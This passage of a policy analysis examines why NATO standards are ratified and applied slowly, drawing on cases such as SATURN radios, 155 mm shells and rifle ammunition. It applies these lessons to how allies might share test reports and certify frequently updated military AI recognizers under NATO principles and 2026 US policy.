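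Six weeks may also be too long. At the pace NATO's Claudio Palestini estimated for 2023–2025, drone tactics would change two or three times before the acceptance lapsed, and the expiry date doesn't show that version 13 still works until then. But with a shorter limit, B's testers are more likely to be late, and B would then have to ground a recognizer that may be perfectly good or let its commanders fly it without a valid approval.

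## Why NATO standards are ratified late or not applied

Countries A, B and C could agree on expiry dates, notice deadlines and report formats among themselves. Rules for every ally would usually be set through a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG). STANAGs cover subjects such as radio signals, rifle ammunition and, in STANAG 4107, factory inspections. The NATO Standardization Office's *List of Current NATO Standards*, a database extract apparently from late 2020, contained 1,054 agreements and recommendations. Some took decades to come into use, and some allies don't fully apply the ones they have ratified.

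### From proposal to review

The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (AAP-03, 2022) divides a STANAG's life into seven phases. Suppose A wants a STANAG on how allies report changes to AI recognizers.

Anyone with an interest can propose a NATO standard. The committee responsible for the subject asks the allies whether they need the standard and can spare the experts to write it. If either answer is no, the committee may drop the proposal. If NATO's leaders order a standard at a summit, the committee can't reject it.

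The committee then approves a detailed task with a named working group, a deadline and conditions for publication. Publication can depend on how many allies ratify the standard and which ones do. The working group has to look first for a civilian standard to adopt, then for a NATO standard to modify, then for a civilian body to write one with. It writes a new standard itself only if all three searches fail.

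The draft next goes to governments for ratification. This means a formal reply, not necessarily a vote in parliament. *Monitoring STANAG Implementation* (Myriounis, 2018) describes how the Greek general staff prepares its reply. Its experts ask whether Greece has the equipment or forces that the standard covers and whether it needs to work with allies in that area. They then check how the standard would affect the budget, the law, doctrine, training and patents, and forecast when Greece could apply it.

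If the replies meet the committee's conditions and nobody has objected, the Standardization Office gives the allies another 10 working days to object and publishes the STANAG if none does. If the replies fall short, the committee can extend the deadline, send the draft back or abandon it. A committee that does nothing for six months gets a warning, and after another six months the office withdraws the draft.

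After publication, the allies apply the standard, report that they have done so, and review the text at least every five years. A change with no significant impact on the standard's users needs only the committee's approval and appears as a new version. A larger change produces a new edition, and every ally has to go through ratification again. The committee decides which kind a change is. Correcting the name of a vehicle would surely need only the committee's approval. Tightening the acceptable failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would probably count as a larger change, because it would raise the number of clean trials required from 2,995 to 5,990.

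AAP-03 also has a fast track for urgent needs, but it has the same phases with shorter deadlines. The committee can use it only in exceptional cases, can't override an ally's objection, and must review the result within two years.

### Six possible replies

| Reply | What the country promises | Counts towards publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying and implementing | The whole standard, by a stated date | Yes |
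| Ratifying and implementing, with reservations | The standard with stated exceptions, by a stated date | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation | The whole standard, with no date | Yes |
| Ratifying, future implementation, with reservations | The standard with stated exceptions, and no date | Yes |
| Not ratifying | Nothing | No |
| Not participating | Nothing | No |

The first four replies count equally as ratifications, so if the committee asked only for a certain number of ratifications, NATO could publish a STANAG that no ally had set a date for applying. A country that doesn't ratify need not delay the others, but the process stops if that country also objects to publication within the time limit.

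These rules help countries reach agreement, but they make it harder to know how far allies can rely on it. Suppose C ratifies A's STANAG with a reservation about reporting failures. B would find C on the list of ratifying countries but couldn't count on hearing from C when its drones started mistaking ambulances for trucks, so B has to read the reservations as well as the list.

### The magazine that isn't a NATO standard

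In 1970 NATO set out to find a common rifle and a second rifle calibre. It tested competing national designs from 1977 to 1980. *Weapons & Sensors*, a 2009 presentation by Arvidsson, the chairman of NATO's weapons working group, reports that the allies couldn't agree on a rifle and that some of the designs were still prototypes. They did agree on a Belgian 5.56 mm round. In *NATO Infantry Weapons Standardization*, Zhou (2016) found no plans for a common rifle in the 2020s.

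Arvidsson told his audience that there was no such thing as a "STANAG magazine", although people often use the term for these rifles. According to Army Technology, NATO had tried to standardize a magazine, but "this never happened". A buyer who relied on the label in 2009 therefore had no ratified NATO document to check the magazine against. A buyer of an AI model labeled "allied-standard" would have the same problem if the allies had never finished the standard.

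### A radio that took 35 years

SATURN is a NATO radio standard that resists jamming by hopping rapidly between frequencies. The US Air Force and several allies developed an early version in the 1980s. *SATURN radio connects U.S. forces to allies* (Waters, 2020) reports that France and Britain adopted it in 1989, but that the United States declined because of the cost of fielding it. In July 2018, Waters writes, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all the US armed services to replace their older system, HAVE QUICK II, with SATURN by October 1, 2024. By 2020 the United States had more than 18,000 radios to replace.

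The American decision came 29 years after the British and French one, and the American deadline was 35 years after it. Waters writes of adoption, not ratification, so the United States may have been late in applying the standard rather than in signing it. Either way, American pilots couldn't use SATURN with the allies who had it.

It isn't clear whether the United States met its deadline. GovConExec's *Northrop Grumman to Integrate NATO Radio System Into Japan's E-2D Fleet* states that SATURN replaced the old system in 2024. But *Rohde und Schwarz to Support Transition to SATURN*, an April 2025 press release from Rohde & Schwarz, a manufacturer that helped develop SATURN, described the replacement as still to come. Some forces were probably still changing over.

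AAP-03 allows NATO to set a start date for a standard that all countries must apply at the same time. But NATO bases that date on the countries' own forecasts, so it can't use the date to hurry a country that has no budget for new radios.

### Fourteen exceptions for one shell

Allies can also ratify a standard on time but reserve the right to deviate from it. In Reuters' *NATO urges common standards and curbs on protectionism to boost artillery output* (2023), Admiral Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's Military Committee, said that 14 countries had done this with the standard for 155 mm artillery ammunition. NATO had 31 members at the time, so the chance that two members picked at random would both have no exception was at most 29%.

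Bauer concluded that there were 14 types of shell. He blamed countries that protected their own arms makers, and compared those companies to printer manufacturers, who earn their money from ink. When a company's guns take only its own shells, he told Reuters, armies have to buy their shells from it too. The price of a shell had risen from 2,000 to 8,000 euros since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though a sudden shortage would have raised it even if there had been only one type.

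The printer comparison is slightly overstated, because the shells do fit. Deccan Herald's *NATO to make fresh push for common arms standards* reported a year later that all howitzers could still use the different rounds, but that crews had to enter each shell's specification. Janes heard at a May 2024 conference that Ukrainian gunners could fire American shells because the United States sent the firing tables with them, while other European countries could fire only shells they had produced themselves. So the Europeans lacked data rather than matching shells. B would be in a similar position if A's recognizer loaded correctly on B's drones but came without test results for B's cameras.

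A NATO official quoted in *Reuters* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) said the war had shown that NATO's standardization was "good on paper but not so good in the field". A full remedy is still some way off, as NATO (2026) announced in July that a multinational project would set the parameters for a "future fully interchangeable" 155 mm round.

### Tank rounds that need a second approval

Even full ratification doesn't guarantee that an army will use a standard. In February and March 2023, NATO's Standardization Office and a team from the US Army War College surveyed three of the alliance's eight multinational battlegroups, which station troops from several allies together in eastern Europe. Nielsen reports in *NATO Review article argues that now is the time to push for …* that the survey found procedures, rather than engineering, were the main obstacle to sharing ammunition.

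Nielsen gives the example of 120 mm tank ammunition. A manufacturer can make and test a round under STANAG 4385, and an ally can have tank guns built for it. But national policy will often still require the ally to put the round through its own long and expensive qualification before a crew may fire it.

Mistaken beliefs about the rules add to the problem. Some troops assumed that swapping ammunition with an ally would break national procedures even when it wouldn't. Higher-ranking staff assumed that the restrictions would lapse in a war, which was wrong in almost every case. If an alliance discovers this only after a war starts, its tank crews will have ammunition nearby that they aren't allowed to fire.

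Sources differ on how much of the tank-gun standard is still in force. Nielsen treats STANAG 4385 as current, while European Security & Defence reports that NATO cancelled its old agreements on 105 mm and 120 mm tank guns more than a decade ago. The agreements were obsolete, and some countries thought they obstructed innovation. The sources may be referring to different documents, one on ammunition and the others on guns.

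### How many allies report using a standard

A's recognizer would come under NATO's rules on intelligence and surveillance, and some figures on their implementation are public. Slides NATO prepared for the allies' military representatives give the number of countries that had reported implementing each doctrine. The slides go up to 2018, when the alliance had 29 members.

| Doctrine | Published | Countries reporting implementation |
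|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 2013 | 11 |
| Intelligence, counter-intelligence and security | 2016 | 12 |
| Joint intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 2016 | 12 |
| Imagery intelligence | 2018 | 7 |

Seven reports isn't a bad start for the imagery intelligence doctrine, which was new, but older doctrines don't seem to have many more. The oldest of the 11 that NATO counted, on deploying forces, dates from 2008 and had the most reports, but only 14.

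These figures probably understate how many countries use the doctrines, since a country can apply one without filing a report. They also show how little NATO knows about which countries apply them. NATO's ratification charts put countries that promised to implement a standard but gave no date in the same category as countries that never replied. This is harsher than AAP-03, which counts an undated promise in favor of publication, and probably more realistic.

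NATO's auditors don't appear to have published a report on standardization. According to *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO* (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, 2025), the alliance's military headquarters writes an annual one that identifies shortfalls but doesn't prescribe remedies. Deni and colleagues found that the allies had no common way to measure how well their forces work together and no standard format for the data. NATO's database of lessons from exercises and operations has several hundred entries about interoperability but no structured way to use them. Britain developed and tested a measuring tool for its army, then stopped for lack of resources.

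### Why rifle ammunition worked

The allies' most successful standard, for 7.62 mm rifle ammunition, began with a British concession. In 1947 British experts chose a .280-inch bullet for a new rifle, and the resulting cartridge had about half the recoil of the old one. The United States wanted its own round. Winston Churchill put cooperation with the Americans ahead of adopting the British rifle alone, according to War on the Rocks. NATO standardized the American calibre in 1953.

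With the second calibre, 5.56 mm, the allies avoided the argument about rifles by standardizing only the ammunition. They chose five existing rifles as references, one each from Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy and the United States. In one test, each reference rifle fires 500 rounds of a new design: 160 at 52 °C, 180 at 21 °C and 160 at −54 °C. A single failure in the strictest category of defect is enough to reject the design.

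That makes 2,500 rounds, not far from the 2,995 clean encounters in a full test of A's recognizer. But an ammunition maker goes through this test only once for each design. By January 2006 NATO had qualified 17 designs, sponsored by 12 countries, in about 19 years, while A issues 17 versions of its recognizer in 34 weeks.

Common test centres helped the standard succeed. Geddes (2007), a US delegate to the NATO group in charge, described its method as "direct evidence testing" at certified centres, so no country has to rely on another's claim about a result. Manufacturers also have a reason to take part, because the ammunition partnership at NATO's procurement agency buys only qualified designs of standard rifle and machine-gun ammunition.

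The standard's structure matters most for AI. The STANAG sets out what a 5.56 mm round must do without naming any manufacturer's product, so a new design can join the list when it passes the tests, and 32 governments don't have to ratify the change.

Even so, some qualified rounds failed in service. In 2006 a US airborne battalion trained with British ammunition that had passed NATO's tests, and in two of its companies at least six bolts broke in one afternoon. In *Maintaining Overmatch and Standardization for Future NATO Small Arms*, Zhou traces the failures to the gas pressure that drives the rifle's mechanism. The STANAG set a minimum pressure but no maximum, and the British round drove the American M4 carbine too hard. The M4 wasn't a reference rifle, just as B's drones wouldn't be part of A's tests. The M16A4 was a reference rifle, but its parts also wore out early. At least ten years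 after the failures, Zhou was still recommending a maximum pressure for the next standard.

### Which causes matter most

Cost explains SATURN better than it explains the other cases. Greece's Myriounis put the cost of making systems work together at up to 40% of the budget for buying and maintaining them, but gave no source. Installing a new version of a recognizer costs far less than replacing 18,000 radios. The expense for AI would be in testing, and each ally that insisted on doing its own would have to pay for it.

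National rules are therefore the biggest danger to a STANAG on AI. They stopped crews from sharing tank rounds that met a common standard, and they would allow B's authority to repeat A's tests however good A's report was. European Security & Defence calls national certification laws a serious issue even for ammunition, and describes a NATO Ammunition Recognition Program meant to address it. Doctrine and environmental law can also interfere. A country that bans an ingredient may have to substitute another, which can change how a shell flies.

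Industry is almost as important a cause. Contracts for large guns often restrict which ammunition an army can use without losing the guarantee, and manufacturers guard their technical data. An AI supplier would have the same motives. It could refuse to support a recognizer after B had connected it to another company's monitor, or treat its training records as a trade secret.

The need for consensus explains less of the delay than is often claimed. Getting 32 countries to agree is slow, but the allies ratified STANAG 5665, a standard for military 5G, in February 2026, only 28 months after specialists first met about it. techUK's *The 18-Month Train* (2026) explains that the group selected from specifications that phone companies already use instead of designing military ones. Its author took part in the work and now works in industry, so he or she has an interest in praising this approach,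 and ratification doesn't mean that armies are using the standard. Still, the case shows that allies can agree fairly quickly when civilian engineers have settled the technical questions. Those questions haven't been settled for AI recognizers, even in civil aviation.

Weak reporting makes it hard to see which countries don't apply a standard, though it doesn't prevent them from applying it. Attendance is also poor. In 2018, each of NATO's six boards for military standards had between 4 and 11 allies that missed more than half of its meetings. A country that was absent when a standard was drafted is more likely to find a problem with it at ratification.

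### Years against fortnights

| Interval | Length | New versions of A's recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Final wait before publication | 10 working days | 1 |
| Fast-track standard, publication to first review | Up to 2 years | 52 |
| Military 5G, first meeting to ratification | 28 months | About 60 |
| Ordinary review cycle | Up to 5 years | 130 |
| Second rifle calibre, decision to standard | About 10 years | 260 |
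| SATURN, British and French adoption to US deadline | 35 years | 910 |

Even the last formality before publishing a STANAG takes as long as one of A's updates, so a STANAG that named the approved version of the recognizer would be out of date on the day it appeared.

The comparison is less damaging if the STANAG contains only rules. A rule that A must announce an update before B installs it applies equally to version 13 and version 130. The rifle-ammunition standard has outlasted many designs in this way. The allies could do the same for AI by putting interfaces, test methods and notice rules in the STANAG, and pass marks and test images in documents they can change faster.

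### A stable agreement with faster documents

AAP-03 allows such a division. Besides STANAGs and the standards they cover, it provides for related documents such as implementation guides and catalogues of national data. The committee can approve these separately, without another round of ratification.

| Rule | Where it would go | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report updates and failures, with deadlines | STANAG | Every ally, by ratification |
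| What counts as an encounter and as a failure; what a test report contains | The standard it covers | The committee if the change is small; otherwise every ally |
| Pass marks, vehicle types, terrain and weather | Related document | The committee |
| Hidden test images | Each country's own collection | That country |

The test images have to stay outside the committee. If the committee met every three months, A would issue six or seven versions between meetings, and an opponent could change its netting several times. B should be able to add a picture of a netted tank to its hidden set the day it gets one. Pass marks, though, don't need to change every fortnight, and a developer would have good reason to complain if they did.

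Pass marks are the hardest item to assign to either the ratified standard or a related document. Under AAP-03, a related document helps countries understand and apply a standard, but an ally could fairly argue that a maximum failure rate is a requirement and so belongs in the text that governments ratify. The allies could avoid this dispute by sharing test results and letting each country set its own pass mark. Country B might then reject a version that country C accepts, but both would know that their different pass marks were the reason.

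NATO's experience with artillery data is a stronger reason for doubt. Countries could add results to AOP-29, the compilation of artillery tests, without ratifying anything new, yet it fell about 30 years behind. NATO expected to release a digital, "living" edition by the end of 2025, but that will not speed up updates unless countries send in their data.

Rifle ammunition probably did better because the manufacturer or country that submits a design for testing benefits when it passes. A country that reports a result to AOP-29, by contrast, mostly helps other countries' gunners. The allies could create the same incentive for AI by treating any version as unapproved until A has filed that version's fingerprint and test report. A would then have to keep the list current if it wanted B and C to fly its updates.

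Test methods may also be a poor choice for the stable part. The missing pressure limit shows how long a gap in a ratified standard can last, and testers know much less about recognizers than about rifle rounds. Suppose the first edition did not require that encounters come from many separate flights. B might then overestimate how much A's results prove. If the committee judged the correction significant, every ally would have to ratify it. It would be safer for the STANAG to require only a description of the method, and to keep the detailed procedure where the committee can amend it.

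A non-binding NATO recommendation would be quicker still because countries approve it without ratifying it. But AAP-03 reserves recommendations for practices unrelated to interoperability, and three countries that share a recognizer need their rules to work together.

The same division could work for NATO's planned AI certification standard, but it wouldn't remove the obstacle the tank crews met. Under a STANAG, B can know exactly how A tested version 13, and B's own regulations can still require B to test it again. To avoid the repeat test, B's government would have to change its regulations as well as ratify the STANAG, or at least let its authority accept an ally's report for the conditions the report covers.

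## Whether allies agree on what military AI must satisfy

Even if B changed its regulations to let its authority accept A's test reports, the two countries could reach different verdicts from the same report. If both agree that version 13 of the recognizer misidentifies 8 vehicles in 10,000, it would pass in a country that allows 10 errors in 10,000 and fail in one that allows 5.

Differences like this are fairly easy to settle, because a version that meets the stricter limit meets both. Allies have more trouble when they ask for different kinds of evidence. If B wants to know where every training image came from and A never kept a record, testing can't recover that information. A shared certificate therefore needs shared requirements as well as shared tests, and NATO has been working on them since 2021.

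### NATO's six principles

In October 2021, allied defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy, which set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

Under NATO's reliability principle, an AI application must have explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and robustness are subject to testing within those uses throughout its life. The principle therefore covers A's fortnightly updates, and testing only the first version wouldn't be enough. Traceability includes using sources and procedures that others can review. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

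None of NATO's six principles sets an acceptable failure rate or a required number of trials. Countries can test through NATO's procedures or their own, and the principles don't change their existing obligations. Country B could set a failure limit ten times as strict as country A's, and both would still comply with the reliability principle.

The principles also required little of Washington at the time. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that they strongly reflect five principles the Pentagon had adopted a year earlier.

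### A certification standard due in 2023

In October 2022 the ministers agreed to set up a Data and AI Review Board, to which each ally nominates one member. NATO announced that the board's first task would be to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The board began work on February 7, 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to finish the standard by the end of that year. The standard was supposed to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly for governability, traceability and reliability.

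It is unclear whether the board ever finished the standard. In May 2024, almost five months after the deadline, NATO adviser Mimi Nguyen's slides, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, listed the board among the alliance's milestones but no completed standard. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a page updated on November 30, 2026, includes the board's first meeting but no completed standard either. NATO may have issued a finished standard internally, but manufacturers couldn't build a recognizer to meet it without being able to read it.

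NATO planned a process standard, which covers how people run a project, so even if it were finished, A could comply with it and still release a bad version. NATO's own bodies would have to comply, but member countries could choose whether to use it. NATO also told the board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly, so the alliance was worried about delay well before Washington changed its policy.

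In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, said that his team had worked with NATO on a version of its own toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who develop or buy AI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that the NATO version isn't public. Johnson hoped that if allies aligned their processes, the United States might not need to repeat the review of a model that an ally had certified. B and C want this kind of mutual acceptance, but Johnson described it as a possibility and gave no example.

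### Test centres without a common test

When NATO's leaders revised the alliance's AI strategy in July 2024, they promised "key elements" of an alliance-wide arrangement for TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). It would use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Breaking Defense noted that the wording was firmer than in 2021. National centres "could support" NATO's plans for AI then, whereas the new arrangement "will utilize" DIANA's network.

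The network grew from 90 to 182 test centres in March 2024, and NATO gave the total as 200 in early 2026. The centres' results would be hard to combine without a common definition of a trial. The revised strategy's only promise on common methods was a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in testing and certification, and NATO's page doesn't include one.

NATO has six principles, a board to promote them and a large network of test centres, but no public NATO document sets a pass mark for military AI that member countries must apply.

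### The Pentagon's 30-day aim

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War, as his government now calls the Department of Defense. He directed officials to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models (Department of War, 2026).

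Thirty days isn't much time, but new AI models can come out almost as quickly. Google releases a new version of Gemini about every five weeks, so a headquarters that took the full 30 days each time would have the newest version in service for only about five days before the next release.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and restrictions on sharing data. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The department's manual on operational tests of AI is policy, not law, so the board could apparently waive that too, though it is unclear whether it has. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

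Thirty days would leave time for replays and some fresh trials. But the strategy sets a deployment deadline without requiring a minimum amount of testing first, so officials under pressure will be tempted to cut the tests.

Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He rejected what he called "equitable AI" and ordered the department to avoid models with ideological tuning and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

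However, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offers a self-assessment toolkit that still refers teams to the department's old AI ethical principles. It appears to be an earlier toolkit under a new name. An older CDAO page described a "Responsible AI" toolkit in nearly the same words, but the newer page calls it "AI Assurance" and no longer mentions "ethical considerations" among the things teams should address.

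### NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It also calls for faster adoption but sets stricter requirements for control. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

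That would help A with its rented base model, which the supplier could otherwise replace without notice. But the memorandum doesn't define a material modification, so a supplier could retrain a model, get the same average accuracy and call the change immaterial, even if thousands of individual answers had changed. The memorandum also protects only the US government. If B rents the same model, the supplier could change it with the US government's approval and without telling B, unless B's own contract has a similar clause.

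Trump also ordered standard TEVV methods, including methods for checking that high-security systems meet requirements and for keeping those systems in service. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit the methods to the White House. The order provides for publishing them only "where appropriate" and doesn't mention giving them to allies. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline or whether anyone outside the US government has seen the methods. Until B and C can read the methods, they can't tell whether an American pass means the same as one of theirs.

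In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials read the memorandum differently. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, stresses that the government is taking testing in-house. Under President Biden, a civilian standards institute tested frontier models on a voluntary basis, while the government pressed for shared international norms. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out. Nguyen's point matters more to allies in practice, because they can read a civilian institute's publications but will see classified test methods only if Washington shares them.

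### What Europeans have proposed

The closest thing to a common European text is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Experts from industry, universities and defence ministries wrote it, including two of the Airbus engineers who tried civil aviation's process on invented military systems. They recommend relying more on run-time assurance, managing changes to AI systems incrementally, and developing a standard way to evaluate the generative models that armed forces use. They also call for better test facilities and a plan for defence AI standards.

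These ideas fit a changing system better than NATO's principles do, because they cover what happens after the first certificate. But the agency offers the paper as "food for thought" and a reference for later research, so no ministry has to act on it. The paper is also mainly for EU member states, which leaves out Britain, Norway, Turkey, the United States and Canada. Britain has its own directive, JSP 936, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* describes good governance as fundamental to a culture of responsible AI.

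European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep to the principles the allies had agreed, according to a November 24, 2026 brief by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank. ICDS (2026) says Washington has since dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. It now puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans concentrate on making military AI safe, transparent and accountable.

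That description is fair for Hegseth's strategy but too strong for NSPM-11, which requires testing and directs agencies to keep control of what suppliers change. ICDS itself urges European allies to accelerate the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and to prepare to use it without American help.

### The costs of delay and of haste

ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) bases its case for speed on past wars, in which countries that adopted new technology well gained an advantage over those that fell behind. Both sides in Ukraine are now changing their drones quickly and on a large scale. An ally that spends three months approving a model may fight with an older one than its opponent has. It may also have no choice about which model to test, since Washington decides which allies can use the most capable American models for cyber operations (Stanciuc, *US control of frontier AI looms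 over NATO summit*, 2026).

The argument is strong when updates are reliably better, but less so when a few of them are much worse. Suppose A's headquarters uses a language model to summarize 500 intelligence reports a week. The old model seriously misstates 20 of them. Nine updates in ten cut that to 10, but the tenth raises it to 100. If A installs every update at once, it should expect

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 misstated reports a week

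which is hardly better than keeping the old model. Now suppose A spends two days on a test that passes every good update and catches four out of five bad ones, and keeps the old model whenever an update fails. The expected number falls to 12.6, not far from the 11 that a perfect test would allow. A three-month campaign would leave the headquarters with 20 a week for the whole three months. On these figures, A should test quickly, and neither skip the test nor wait for a complete one.

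A's partners also bear the risk. If half of the summaries go to officers from B and C, a bad update gives them about 50 misstated reports a week from a model their governments never approved. A chose that risk and benefits from moving early, but B's soldiers may act on the mistakes, and B's lawyers may have to answer for them. An ally that moves fast should at least tell the others what it has installed and what it skipped.

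### Where the requirements overlap

The American and NATO texts differ more in tone than in what they require of a recognizer. NSPM-11 calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms.

| Requirement | NATO's principles | US policy in 2026 | Could the same evidence serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Testing within well-defined uses, throughout the system's life | The system performs as required under given conditions | Yes, if both sides define a failure the same way |
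| Robustness | Testing within those same uses | Performance holds up in varied circumstances, even outside the intended conditions | Partly; the US definition calls for additional trials |
| Traceability of versions | Sources and procedures that others can review | The government knows of and approves suppliers' material changes | Yes for fingerprints and lists of changes |
| Ability to disengage | People can disengage or deactivate the system | People can monitor the system and take corrective action | Yes, if the test includes switching it off |
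| Explainability | The system is appropriately understandable | Not among the four words | No |
| Bias | Steps to minimize unintended bias | No ideological tuning; benchmarks for objectivity | For vehicle recognition, mostly yes |
| Speed | No deadline | New models in use within 30 days of public release | Only if the tests fit into the time |

The American definition of robustness is stricter than NATO's. For a recognizer approved only for farmland, farmland tests could satisfy NATO's wording, but NSPM-11 would also require A to find out how well it works in snow or with a dirty lens. Nobody can approve a change or review a procedure without knowing which version it concerns, so both sides need the fingerprints and change lists that A would send to B, even though neither text mentions version numbers.

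For chatbots, bias may be the allies' sharpest disagreement. NATO wants to minimize biases based on traits such as gender and ethnicity, while Hegseth wants ideology out of the models. For systems that recognize vehicles, the two sides would probably look at the same numbers. If A trained its recognizer mostly on ambulances marked with a red cross, the recognizer might miss those marked with a red crescent. A European official could call that unintended bias and an American could call it poor reliability, but both could see the problem by comparing the error rates for each marking.

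"Any lawful use" limits what a supplier can forbid, and the department could still certify a model for a single task, which would meet NATO's demand for well-defined uses. For general-purpose models, however, the two conflict in practice. The Pentagon wants to give leading models to its three million civilian and military personnel, and no test campaign could cover everything they might ask.

Contract terms can also leave the allies without a shared source of evidence. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop its limits on using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. If A drops a supplier like this and B keeps it, A will have no reason to go on testing the model, and B will have to test it alone.

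### One test report, three verdicts

Suppose A tests version 14 of its recognizer by replaying 5,000 recorded encounters over farmland, 100 of them with ambulances. The old version made 12 serious errors on these recordings. The new one corrects 11 of them but makes 3 new ones, for a total of 4. In 2 of the new errors, it mistakes an ambulance for a military truck.

None of the policies sets a pass mark, so each country has to set its own. Suppose country A, following the American preference for speed, releases any version that is clearly better than the last. Version 14 qualifies because it did better than the previous version in 11 of the 14 cases where the two differed. If they were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur only about 3% of the time.

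B applies the reliability principle strictly and requires 95% confidence that the recognizer mistakes fewer than 1% of ambulances for military vehicles. Version 14 fails because it made two such errors in 100 encounters, and at that confidence level its true error rate could be as high as 6.2%. To pass, it would need more than 500 further ambulance encounters without such an error.

C puts traceability first and wants to know where the training images came from. A's report doesn't include this information, so C can't pass or fail the version.

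All three countries accept the same counts, and none of them has made a mistake. If they required one joint certificate, version 14 would have to satisfy all three, and A would have to keep flying version 13, which makes eight more serious errors than version 14 in every 5,000 encounters. If each country decides for itself, A flies version 14, B stays with version 13, and C waits for A's records.

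B's refusal doesn't fully protect it, though. B's headquarters also receives reports from A's drones, which run the version B rejected and may mislabel an ambulance as a military truck. A could reduce that risk by attaching the version number to every report. B's analysts would then know to check the picture themselves before anyone acted on a truck that version 14 had identified.
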